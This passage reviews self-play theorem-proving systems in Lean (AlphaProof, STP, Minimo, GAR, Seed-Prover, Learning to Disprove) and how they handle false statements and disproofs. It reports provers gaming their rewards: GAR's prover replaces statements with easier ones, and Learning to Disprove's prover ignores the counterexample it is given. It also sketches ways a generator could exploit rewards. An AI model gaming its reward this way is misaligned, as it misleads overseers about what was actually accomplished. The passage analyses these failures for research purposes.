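The main training phase took about 80,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and producing the translations took about 100,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues plot how the shares of proved, refuted and undecided training statements changed during training. The share that AlphaProof had proved or refuted rose steadily until only a fraction of the dataset was undecided. They give no percentages in the text, so the refuted share is hard to compare with the estimates for other datasets.

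The curves still show that AlphaProof settled a much larger share of its training set than InternLM2.5-StepProver did of Lean-Workbook-Plus, where 83% of the statements stayed undecided. However, the two datasets may differ in difficulty, and AlphaProof used far more computation. A high settled share is also weak evidence that the translations are accurate, because the prover can settle a mistranslated statement as easily as a correct one, and sometimes more easily.

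AlphaProof also improved on problems outside its training set over the same period. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of historical olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, a level earlier versions did not reach even with far larger searches.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from disproofs, because Hubert and colleagues report no experiment that isolates their effect. Such an experiment would need at least three versions of the system, with the same statements and the same total computation: one that only attempts proofs, one that also attempts disproofs and removes refuted statements but does not train on the disproofs, and AlphaProof as published. Comparing the first two would show whether removing false statements justifies the computation spent looking for disproofs, and comparing the last two would show whether the disproofs are useful as training data.

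### Training on variants of one problem

For problems that remain unsolved after a long search, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. It generates variants of the problem and continues training the network from the main phase on them. The statements in the main phase are translations, but most of the variants are conjectures that a model invented.

Google's Gemini model writes the variants after seeing examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs. The variants include simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. An ordinary program adds more by systematically changing hypotheses and conclusions. Promising variants, for example those whose text closely resembles the target problem, become starting points for further variants, in up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates, the system has hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem.

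Before training, AlphaProof checks only that Lean can read a variant, not that it is true. Small changes can easily produce false statements, as a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad illustrates. Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to prove

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's proof. It first uses the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d², then finishes with a tactic for nonlinear inequalities.

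The following variants are invented for illustration. In a simplification with two numbers, the goal is to prove that (a + 2b) · aᵃ · bᵇ < 1 when a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1. The same inequality of means bounds the left side by (a + 2b)(a² + b²), which equals 1 − b(1 − 2b²) because a = 1 − b. This is below 1 because b is at most 1/2, so the variant is true. Its proof gives practice in the step the original problem needs.

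A program could also delete the condition that a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, which in the Lean version also ensures that a, b and c are positive. Without it, a = b = c = 0 and d = 1 is a counterexample, because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1, which makes the left side 4. If the program instead keeps the order but weakens d > 0 to d ≥ 0, then a = 1 and b = c = d = 0 makes the left side equal to 1, so the strict inequality fails.

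Both disproofs only involve choosing simple numbers and calculating, so they give no practice with the inequality of means. But they remove the false variants from the schedule, which matters more in this phase because budgets grow faster. According to Hubert and colleagues, an attempt starts with 125 simulations and the budget doubles with every recent failure. They list no separate limit for this phase. If the limit is still 16,000, a variant reaches it after seven failures, when a statement in the main phase would have a budget of only 750. Those seven attempts use almost 16,000 simulations in total, compared with about 2,900 in the main phase.

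Once AlphaProof proves the target problem, the scheduler stops work on it and all its variants. On a benchmark of 258 historical olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and to 58.3% with 500. On Putnam competition problems, the rates were 39.4%, 45.5% and 56.1%. These gains come from far more computation and from the variants as a whole, and Hubert and colleagues do not separate the contribution of false variants.

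### Refuting wrong answers at the 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Experts translated these five into Lean by hand, so mistranslation was a smaller concern. But four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof needed a specific answer to insert before it could start on a proof.

Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers per problem, aiming to include the correct one, and it did so for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to refute each candidate with a tree search of up to 10 minutes. A full attempt with training on variants took two to three days for each problem it solved, so even a modest reduction in candidates could save a lot of time.

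The results varied greatly by problem:

| Problem | Wrong candidates refuted | Wrong candidates left out of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (algebra) | 99% | About 5 |
| 2 (number theory) | 98% | About 10 |
| 6 (algebra) | 7% | About 464 |

The last column is based on the assumption that all 500 candidates were different and one was correct. Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaProof refuted the vast majority of the wrong candidates. This is true for problems 1 and 2 but not for problem 6. They give no figure for problem 5, which also required an answer and which AlphaProof did not solve.

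The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. A short calculation can refute a wrong answer such as "all integers", which fails at α = 1 and n = 2 because the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

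Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for all x and y, at least one of the equations f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) holds. It asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every such function. The answer is 2. To refute the answer 3, the prover has to prove that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than two values, which is the hard part of the original problem. The same is true of every candidate above 2.

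The answer 1 is also difficult to refute, because the counterexample is an unusual function rather than a number, such as f(x) = ⌊x⌋ minus the fractional part of x. For this function, f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is an integer and −2 otherwise. The prover also has to check that f satisfies the condition for all pairs of rational numbers. Only candidates below 1 are easy to refute, since f(x) = x satisfies the condition and f(r) + f(−r) then takes one value.

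A quick refutation test is most useful when wrong answers have simple counterexamples. When refuting a wrong answer takes nearly as much work as proving the right one, failing to refute a candidate in ten minutes of search hardly makes it more likely to be correct.

### NanoProof: a similar scheduler without disproofs

NanoProof, which Kripner and Straka built at Charles University in Prague, follows AlphaProof's search method but has only about a billion parameters. It trains on 96,967 machine-translated statements, and its training data, code and weights are public.

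NanoProof's scheduler also begins with a fixed number of attempts at each statement. It then lowers the priority of statements that the prover has proved several times in a row and of statements it has never proved, so that more attempts go to those at the edge of the prover's ability. Any statement with a one-tactic proof also gets lower priority, since no shorter proof is possible.

The system does not try to disprove statements and stores only successful proofs for training. A false statement therefore remains permanently unproved, alongside true ones that are too hard. The scheduler samples it less often but has no basis for removing it. Kripner and Straka do not estimate how many of their training statements are false.

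Each visit uses little compute, however, because NanoProof always gives a training attempt 64 simulations. With eight initial attempts, as in AlphaProof, it would run 512 simulations on a false statement before lowering its priority, compared with about 3,700 under AlphaProof's growing budgets. A single attempt in AlphaProof can use up to 16,000 simulations, as many as 250 attempts in NanoProof. The fixed budget limits the compute wasted on false statements but does not identify them, and a true statement that needs a longer search may stay unproved.

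NanoProof solves 50.8% of the test problems in a corrected version of miniF2F, with 16 runs of 512 simulations per problem. AlphaProof solves 96.3% of the same problems with two TPU-minutes per problem. The systems differ in too many other ways for this gap to be evidence for the value of disproofs. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's main training phase alone used about 17,000 times as much computation as their entire project.

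NanoProof would be a practical system for measuring the effect of disproofs. One reinforcement learning run takes 45 hours on four accelerators, and adding the closed negation of each statement as another goal would require few changes to the search. Three independent runs solved between 51.2% and 51.6% of the validation problems in miniF2F. If that small spread is typical, an improvement of one or two percentage points from disproofs might be detectable after a few runs with them and a few without.

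## STP, Minimo and GAR: rewards for conjectures that are hard to prove

Some self-play systems train the conjecture generator along with the prover. They reward the generator for statements that are hard for the current prover to prove, so that the training problems get harder as the prover improves.

The simplest reward for difficulty is 1 minus the prover's pass rate. A theorem earns 0 if the prover proves it in every attempt, and 0.75 if it succeeds in a quarter of them. Every false statement, such as the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, earns the maximum of 1. A generator trained on this reward would learn to write false statements, which are easy to produce, for example by adding 1 to one side of a true equation.

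Minimo, STP and GAR avoid this by treating a statement as hard only if the prover has proved it at least once. This excludes every false statement as long as the proof checker is sound. It also excludes true statements that the prover can't yet prove, so the generator gets no reward for a good conjecture that is slightly too difficult. None of the three systems tries to disprove the statements left unproved.

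### Minimo: difficulty from the proof itself

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. A small language model with random initial weights writes conjectures and guides the proof search in Peano, a simple formal system. The model can choose only symbols that continue a well-formed statement, so its conjectures are always grammatical, though often false. The researchers ran Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, with five rounds of 200 conjectures each.

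Minimo trains its generator with difficulty labels instead of a numerical reward. When it finds a proof, it calculates the proof's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the current model gave each step. For example, three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a likelihood of 0.01. The statements with the least likely 10% of proofs are labeled "hard", those with the most likely 50% are labeled "trivial", and the rest are labeled "easy". The model learns to write statements that match a given label, and in the next round Minimo prompts it for hard ones. Minimo can't calculate a likelihood without a proof, so a false statement can't be labeled hard.

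The prover proved only about 10–20% of each initial batch. Minimo learns from the failed searches through *hindsight relabelling*, which finds other statements that a search happened to prove. For example, an attempt to prove the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo adds these statements and their proofs to the training data, and one search can yield hundreds of them.

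Without relabelling, the generator came to propose only easy conjectures. In arithmetic, the prover then proved a sharply higher share of them, because many had the conclusion 0 = 0 and a list of unnecessary assumptions. With relabelling, the share fell after the third round, yet the prover kept improving on problems from an educational game about natural numbers. A high share of proved conjectures can therefore be a sign that the conjectures are too easy. Poesia and colleagues suggest that even false conjectures may be worth generating if trying to prove them leads to learning.

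Over the five rounds, the average proof of a generated conjecture about groups grew from 2.67 steps to about 5. Much of the added difficulty came from longer statements. The group conjecture with the longest proof was "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))", where e is the identity element. This is true but mathematically uninteresting, since multiplying by e changes nothing. Requiring a proof does not prevent a generator from making statements hard in this way.

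A search for disproofs would not have helped Minimo much in arithmetic or group theory. Its arithmetic axioms define addition and multiplication and allow induction, but they do not state that 0 differs from 1. They also hold in a structure with a single number, where 2 + 1 = 0 is true. Since that equation is false for the natural numbers, it can be neither proved nor disproved from these axioms. The same goes for false equations about groups, because every equation holds in a group with one element.

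### STP: between one and eight proofs in 32 attempts

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, start from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that already writes Lean proofs, and train it to write conjectures as well. The generator receives a proved statement, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The prover makes 32 attempts at it. The conjecture can enter the generator's training data if it meets three conditions:

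- The pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight successes.
- A successful proof uses the given lemma.
- The shortest proof is not unusually short for the length of the statement. STP removes the 20% of remaining conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length.

STP then weights the selected conjectures so that they resemble the unproved statements in its main dataset. In early experiments without this step, the generator wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when the original statement was about number theory. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another conjecture generator, still lists this narrowing of topics as a weakness of STP. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements with a pass rate below 1/2.

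STP ran for 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proof attempts. It proved 28.5% of the 89,221 machine-translated statements left in LeanWorkbook after duplicates were removed, more than double InternLM2.5-StepProver's share. The final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 3,200 attempts each. With 128 attempts it solved 61.2%, compared with 58.3% when Dong and Ma left the proofs of generated conjectures out of the final training.

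Results from an Isabelle version of STP show why the conjectures were useful. At one stage, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 dataset statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. Up to 53% therefore remained unproved, and Dong and Ma do not estimate how many of those were false.

### GAR: a reward that falls to zero

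In GAR, described by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, the generator combines two problems in ordinary language into a harder one. A separate model translates the result into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts. If p is the pass rate and m is the share of attempts in which the prover altered the statement, the generator's reward is

(1 − p)(1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0.

If four of the 16 attempts succeed and none alters the statement, the reward is 0.75. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, it is 0. GAR then subtracts the average reward of the batch and divides by the standard deviation. A reward of 0 usually becomes negative, so training makes similar statements less likely. This discourages true conjectures that are too hard as strongly as false ones. It also penalizes the generator for the translator's mistakes, because a sound problem earns 0 if its Lean version is false.

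The factor 1 − m addresses a form of cheating in which the prover replaces the statement with an easier one and proves that instead. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties for this, the share of statements that the prover altered at least once rose from 43% to 74% during training. With the penalties, it stayed below 40%.

False conjectures could also earn a reward if the prover alters them. Wang and colleagues write that verification counts a proof of an altered statement as incorrect, but their formula only lowers the prover's reward for such a proof from 1 to 0.5. If such proofs counted towards the pass rate, and the prover altered a false statement in four of 16 attempts and proved the altered version each time, the generator would earn 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

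Requiring a proof also changes which level of difficulty earns the most. Let p now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. All 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, so if the prover never alters the statement, the average GAR reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁶.

This is highest at p ≈ 17%, where it is about 0.78. The table compares three rules, ignoring STP's conditions on lemmas and proof length:

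| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Reward of 1 − pass rate | STP: chance of selection | GAR: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (for example, a false statement) | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 81% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 82% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.50 |

A true statement that the prover can prove once in a thousand attempts therefore gets almost as little reward as a false one. More attempts per statement would shift the highest reward towards harder statements, but the prover would also waste more attempts on every false one.

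GAR's gains were modest. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 181 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F after GAR training, up from 172. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B went from 190 to 196. When Wang and colleagues trained this prover but not the generator, it stayed at 190. This suggests training the generator matters, although six problems is a small difference. On the harder PutnamBench, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 22 to 24 of 660 problems.

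To check whether the conjectures became harder, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 in each round. The original Goedel prover succeeded in 29% of its attempts on the earliest sample and 8% on the last. The prover trained with GAR still succeeded in 22% of its attempts on the last sample, so many of the later conjectures were provable. But these averages do not show how many conjectures had no proof, and the researchers do not report what share were false.

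### What repeated failure shows

When every attempt at a conjecture fails, the probability that it is false depends on how many conjectures are false in general and how hard the true ones are. Suppose that 20% are false and that the prover succeeds in 5% of its attempts on any true one. Sixteen failures in a row are certain for a false statement and have probability 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44 for a true one. Among statements with 16 failures, the share of false ones is therefore

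0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44) ≈ 36%.

With GAR's 16 attempts, almost two thirds of the conjectures that earn 0 for lack of a proof would be true. With 64 attempts, a true conjecture would have only a 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04 chance of remaining unproved, and 87% of the unproved conjectures would be false.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that all true statements are equally hard. Suppose instead that the prover succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts on a quarter of the true statements, and in 5% on the rest:

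| Failed attempts | False, if all true statements have a 5% success rate | False, if a quarter of them have a 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36% | 30% |
| 32 | 56% | 39% |
| 64 | 87% | 49% |
| 256 | More than 99.9% | 56% |

More attempts remove the moderately hard true statements but few of the very hard ones. If the prover could not prove any of that quarter, the share of false statements among those left would never exceed 50%, however many attempts it made. A single disproof shows that a statement is false regardless of these assumptions.

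LeanWorkbook provides a real example. By the end of training, STP had made about 1,500 attempts at each statement it had not proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 of these at random and judged 13 to be unprovable. Two of the seven they counted as provable are also false in Lean:

- One says that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. This fails for a = 0 and b = 1, because 1 divides 1 but 4 is greater than 1.
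- The other compares n divided by the nth root of n! with (1 + 1/n)ⁿ and says that the first is smaller. The Lean version writes the root as a power with exponent 1/n, which Lean rounds down to 0 for n ≥ 2 because n is a natural number. At n = 3 the claim becomes 3 < (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37.

That makes 15 of the 20 false. In a closely related collection, only about 23% of the translated problems that InternLM2.5-StepProver settled were false. The sample is small, but it suggests that false statements build up among the undecided ones as the prover removes those it can prove. At least some of the other five are true, and about 1,500 failures did not distinguish them from the false ones.

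Many of the false statements have simple counterexamples. According to one, the equations x³ + y + z = 1, x + y³ + z = 1 and x + y + z³ = 1 imply x = y = z, but x = 1 and y = z = 0 satisfies all three. A quick test before training could have removed it.

Another false conjecture is that the only functions on the real numbers satisfying f(x + f(y)) = y + f(x + 1) for all x and y are x + 1 and −x + 1. It would pass any such test. The function 1 + g(x) is also a solution whenever g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) and g(g(x)) = x for all x and y. Such functions g exist besides x and −x, but showing this requires the axiom of choice, which gives no formula for them. A prover could still prove the closed negation.

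### What failed attempts do to the prover

Expert iteration discards failed attempts. GAR instead trains the prover with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares attempts at the same statement by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

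Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. If four of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has a normalized reward of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every normalized reward is 0 and the rewards produce no gradient for updating the model. Giving failures −1 instead of 0 would not help, because the average would also be −1.

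GAR drops statements from the prover's training when the pass rate is 0 or above 0.5. Dropping those with a pass rate of 0 loses no useful gradient, but the prover has already made 16 attempts at each. If 20% of statements are false and the prover has a 5% chance of proving each of the others per attempt, all 16 attempts fail on the false 20% and on another 35% that are true. These failures still affect the generator, but the prover learns nothing from 55% of its attempts.

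Failed proof attempts can change the prover when the training method uses a learned baseline. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a Lean prover that receives a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. Its training method, VAPO, uses a second model to predict the reward and, in simplified terms, compares the actual reward with that prediction.

Suppose the second model predicts a reward of 0.2 for a false statement, which corresponds to a 60% chance of success. Every attempt then earns 1.2 less than predicted, so training makes every choice in the attempt less likely, including sensible ones. If the model predicts −1, the difference is 0 and the attempt has no effect. False statements therefore do the most harm when the model gives them a high chance of success.

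*Seed-Prover 1.5* largely avoids this problem by filtering the training set. Before reinforcement learning, it removes every statement that the starting model cannot prove with any of the prompts tried, as well as those the model proves more than three times. During training, the success rate rises from about 50% to nearly 90%. The filter removes false statements, but also true ones that the prover might have managed later. The paper leaves collecting new data with the improved model to future work.

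*Seed-Prover 1.5* does use disproofs to train its *sketch model*, which divides a theorem into lemmas. These lemmas are generated conjectures, and some are false. A model that reasons in ordinary language checks each one, and if it judges any lemma invalid, the sketch model receives a reward of −1 for the whole set. The developers found that this took less computation than disproving lemmas with a theorem prover, but an informal judgment can be wrong. The sketch model receives a reward of 1 only if the set contains at least three lemmas, fits together correctly in Lean and scores at least 0.7 for quality. The quality score favours lemmas that are easier than the original theorem, which discourages extremely hard statements.

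When *Seed-Prover 1.5* works on a theorem, its Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the set of lemmas.

### Using disproofs in the generator's reward

A system that also searches for disproofs could reward its generator in other ways. The table compares GAR's basic rule with three possible changes, where p is the pass rate and d is the share of disproof attempts that succeed. These changes have not been tested in STP, Minimo or GAR.

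| Result | GAR's basic rule | Difficulty reward, but 0 if refuted | Undecided statements left out | Reward for hard disproofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Undecided | 0 | 1 | No effect | No effect |
| Refuted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − d |

Giving refuted statements a reward of 0 would fix the plain difficulty reward only for statements that the prover can refute. The claim about n² + n + 41 would get 0, but the claim that 991n² + 1 is never a perfect square for positive n would still get 1 if the prover missed its enormous counterexample. Training would favour statements that the prover can neither prove nor disprove, including independent ones. GAR's rule already gives refuted statements 0, so a disproof would not change the generator's reward, but it would let the system stop trying to prove the statement.

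Leaving undecided statements out of the generator's training would avoid penalizing true conjectures that are slightly too hard for the prover. Suppose the prover proves half of a batch, refutes 20% and leaves 30% undecided, and the proved statements earn an average reward of 0.8. Under GAR's rule, refuted and undecided statements both earn zero, so the batch average is 0.4 and training discourages both equally. Without the undecided statements, the average is about 0.57. Training still discourages refuted statements but has no direct effect on undecided ones.

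The drawback is that the generator could drift without penalty towards undecided statements, which use the whole search budget. Limiting their share would help. The system could also retry them later at lower priority, as AlphaProof does, and reward the generator once it settles them, but by then the generator may have changed so much that the reward is less useful.

**Rewarding hard disproofs** would encourage false statements that the prover can refute only with effort. Such statements may be better practice than easy theorems, but a generator could exploit the reward. For example, it could generate the statement that no two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 8,051, which is false because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Lean can easily factor a number this small, but the generator could use longer numbers to make the search harder. It would not need to know the factors, since most large numbers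 are not prime. The prover would get better at factoring or guessing, and the generator would get high rewards without producing a new mathematical idea.

The generator could also negate a hard theorem from the training data. A disproof of the negation is essentially a proof of the theorem, so the generator would earn a reward without posing a new problem. A duplicate check would also have to compare each conjecture with the negations of existing statements.

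Rewards for hard proofs have a similar weakness, because the generator could ask for a proof that 8,051 is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. STP makes this harder by requiring that a proof use a given lemma and by weighting towards existing problems. Similar conditions could apply to disproofs. The system could also return the counterexample to the generator as data, as AutoGraphForge does, which gives more information than a zero reward because it shows where the conjecture went wrong.

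### A theory of self-play with only true statements

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when such a system can keep learning new theorems. They represent mathematics as a graph whose nodes are theorems. A prover counts as knowing a theorem if its success rate on that theorem is at least a fixed value q. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover's success rates on them differ by at most q/2. A prover that knows a theorem therefore has a success rate of at least q/2 on each neighbouring theorem.

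The generator moves from known theorems to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on those it can prove. Chen and Li show that if the graph is sufficiently well connected, the number of known theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

This graph contains no false statements, and the generator turns theorems only into other theorems. Adding false statements would not be simple, because every prover has a success rate of 0 on them, so a false statement could never be a neighbour of a known theorem. But real generators often turn a theorem into a false statement with one small change. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime becomes false when the condition n < 40 changes to n < 41. Chen and Li assume that the generator can list a theorem's neighbours, which in practice would require a way to determine which similar statements are true.

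The practical version of their algorithm would still reject false statements, because it samples several proofs of each proposal and keeps the proposal only if one is correct. In the theory, the growth result holds if the prover fails on less than 1/(2κ²) of the proposals, where κ measures how well connected the graph is. Since κ is at least 1, this limit is at most 50%.

If the same argument is applied to a graph that includes false statements, those statements count towards the limit. STP's prover left up to 53% of the generated conjectures unproved, which would be too many for the guarantee to hold. STP could still improve, but this theory would not explain the improvement.

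Rejections also compound over rounds, because each new theorem comes from one that survived the previous round. If the system rejects 20% of proposals each round, it needs about nine times as many starting theorems to have as many left after ten rounds as it would with no rejections. If it rejects 53%, it needs about 1,900 times as many. Chen and Li's framework does not include disproofs, so a rejected statement contributes nothing to training.

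## Learning to Disprove: training a model to find counterexamples

Li and colleagues train two models specifically to disprove statements. They produce the statements by removing hypotheses from proved theorems, which often makes the theorems false. One model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other writes the Lean proof. DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof instead refute model-written statements that were intended as theorems, so their supply of disproofs depends on how often the translator or conjecture generator makes a mistake.

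### Removing a hypothesis from a theorem

The method starts from a theorem with at least two hypotheses, ∀ x, H₁ x → H₂ x → C x. Without H₁, the statement becomes ∀ x, H₂ x → C x. To refute it, a prover has to prove

∃ x, H₂ x ∧ ¬C x.

Any such x must violate H₁, because if it satisfied both H₁ and H₂, the original theorem would make C x true. Each solved problem therefore also proves that the theorem needs H₁.

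For example, if n is odd and n ≥ 5, then n² < 2ⁿ. Without the condition n ≥ 5, the number 3 is a counterexample, because 3² = 9 and 2³ = 8. The target and its proof in Lean are

```lean
theorem odd_square_target :
    ∃ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 ∧ ¬ n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n :=
  ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

Any counterexample must be below 5, and 3 is the only one, since 1² < 2¹ and the theorem covers all odd numbers larger than 3.

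Removing the condition that n is odd, by contrast, leaves a true statement, because n² < 2ⁿ holds for every n ≥ 5. The target therefore has no proof. Removing only hypotheses that appear in the original proof does not prevent this, because a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need. For example, one proof starts at n = 5 and goes from each odd number to the next. Each step multiplies 2ⁿ by 4 and n² by less than 4, so the inequality still holds. This proof relies on n being odd because it covers only odd numbers.

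The problems this method produces are therefore not guaranteed to have counterexamples. When the prover fails on one, the counterexample may be too hard to find or may not exist. Searching for a proof of the shorter statement, as in DeepSeek-Prover's two-sided search, could identify some of the problems that have no counterexample.

The method produces many problems with little computation. Li and colleagues wrote a Lean tactic that removes hypotheses automatically and applied it to 321,929 theorems from four sources, including Mathlib. This gave 575,039 problems, about 1.8 per theorem. Processing a theorem took 0.3 to 0.71 seconds on average, depending on the source, so processing all of them one after another would take about 27 to 63 hours.

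### Two models and two rewards

The proposer is Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model. It receives the target statement, reasons about it in ordinary language and proposes an example. The prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, receives the target and the example and writes a Lean proof. The proposer's prompt does not include the removed hypothesis, so in the example above the proposer would not have the information that it only needs to look below 5.

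If the models learned only from complete solutions, they would learn nothing from most hard problems. Li and colleagues therefore add the easier task of showing that the removed hypothesis can fail. This is necessary for a counterexample but not sufficient. In the example, 1 is odd and violates n ≥ 5, but it satisfies the inequality.

A proof of the full target earns 0.8 and a proof of the easier task earns 0.2, so solving both earns 1. The reward determines the attempt's weight when the models are next fine-tuned.

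The easier task matters most early in training. Suppose the models fully solve 10 of 100 problems and solve only the easier task on another 40. The full solutions have a total weight of 10 and the partial solutions 8, so 44% of the training signal comes from partial solutions. If the models later solve 50 problems fully and 20 partially, the weights are 50 and 4, and the share from partial solutions falls to 7%.

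Li and colleagues tested the effect of the easier task by training the same models with and without it. On 3,000 validation problems, the models trained with both rewards solved about 49% at the first attempt, compared with 43% for those trained only on the full target. With nine attempts, the figures were 54% and 47%. The models trained with both rewards also improved faster.

### When the proof ignores the proposed value

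Lean checks that a counterexample exists, but not that the prover used the one it received. Suppose the proposer wrongly answers 1 in the example above. If the prover uses 3 instead and writes a valid proof, the proposer still earns the full reward. The prover can also replace a correct value with a wrong one. Li and colleagues report that their prover often does this, which makes the rewards inaccurate.

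A stricter target would include the proposed value in the statement. The prover would then have to prove `3 % 2 = 1 ∧ ¬ 3 ^ 2 < 2 ^ 3` and could not choose a different number. Substituting the value is simple for integers but harder for functions and sequences, because the proposer describes them in ordinary language and a person or program has to translate the description into Lean.

A case study in the paper illustrates the difficulty. The theorem concerns a sequence of integers in which, from the fifth term on,

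x(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) + x(n − 3) − x(n − 4).

Its hypotheses also give x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) ≠ 420, and its conclusion is x(14) ≠ 523. The tactic removes the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420. By the recurrence, x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103, so a counterexample must have x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523. The sequence that starts 211, 375, 420, 523 has these values. A random sampler like Plausible's would almost never produce a sequence that obeys the recurrence, but a person can find this one by working backwards.

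The trained models failed in all nine attempts at the problem. In one, the proposer made an algebra mistake and described a sequence of complex numbers instead of integers. In another, it proposed the sequence that starts 211, 375, −103, 0, which Li and colleagues count as a correct answer. However, the prover's prompt contained only four later terms of this sequence, not the starting values that define it. The prover then invented a sequence that breaks the recurrence.

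The supposedly correct answer is not a counterexample either. It has x(13) = −103 and x(14) = 0, so it satisfies both the removed hypothesis and the conclusion, x(14) ≠ 523. It fits the target printed in the October 2026 version of the paper only because that target mistakenly requires the conclusion instead of its negation, x(14) = 523.

It is unclear whether this mistake is limited to one example. If it affected other problems in the dataset, the models practised finding ordinary examples instead of counterexamples on those problems, some of which are included in the validation scores. Results on problems from other sources are therefore better evidence of what the models learned.

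### Results on three benchmarks

Training ran for 56 rounds of about 10,000 problems each, so the models saw each problem once. Li and colleagues then compared the trained pair with other models on three new benchmarks.

For-Counter comes from textbooks of counterexamples. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*, collected 1,216 university-level statements from such books, in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. Most of the statements are true, because textbooks tend to phrase them correctly. For example, "A continuous function need not be differentiable everywhere" is true, and the function |x| proves it. The model Kimina-Autoformalizer translated the collection into 1,058 Lean problems.

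The remaining benchmarks contain about 3,000 problems each and test whether a model can expose errors. Veri-Formalize consists of unprovable Lean translations of problems from FormalMATH. Veri-Reason uses the steps that DSP+ wrote while trying to solve FormalMATH problems. DSP+ is a system that divides a proof into smaller goals.

| Benchmark | Problems | Trained pair, 1 attempt | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained pair, 9 attempts | Best other model, 9 attempts |
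|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 1,058 | 222 | 127 | 302 | 224 |
| Veri-Reason | About 3,000 | 213 | 144 | 295 | 234 |
| Veri-Formalize | About 3,000 | 174 | 111 | 313 | 249 |

The best other models were the open provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Leanabell-Prover and, for Veri-Formalize with nine attempts, Kimina-Prover. The general-purpose models did worse on For-Counter. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 problems at the first attempt, and small models from Google, xAI and OpenAI solved between 19 and 30. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current general-purpose models can do.

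Li and colleagues report the number of solved problems instead of percentages because the benchmarks contain inaccuracies. These could be substantial. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper about another open prover, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that Kimina's translation model passed on only 161 of 300 competition problems. A mistranslation can make a problem impossible or trivial. Comparing the models is still useful because they all attempted the same problems.

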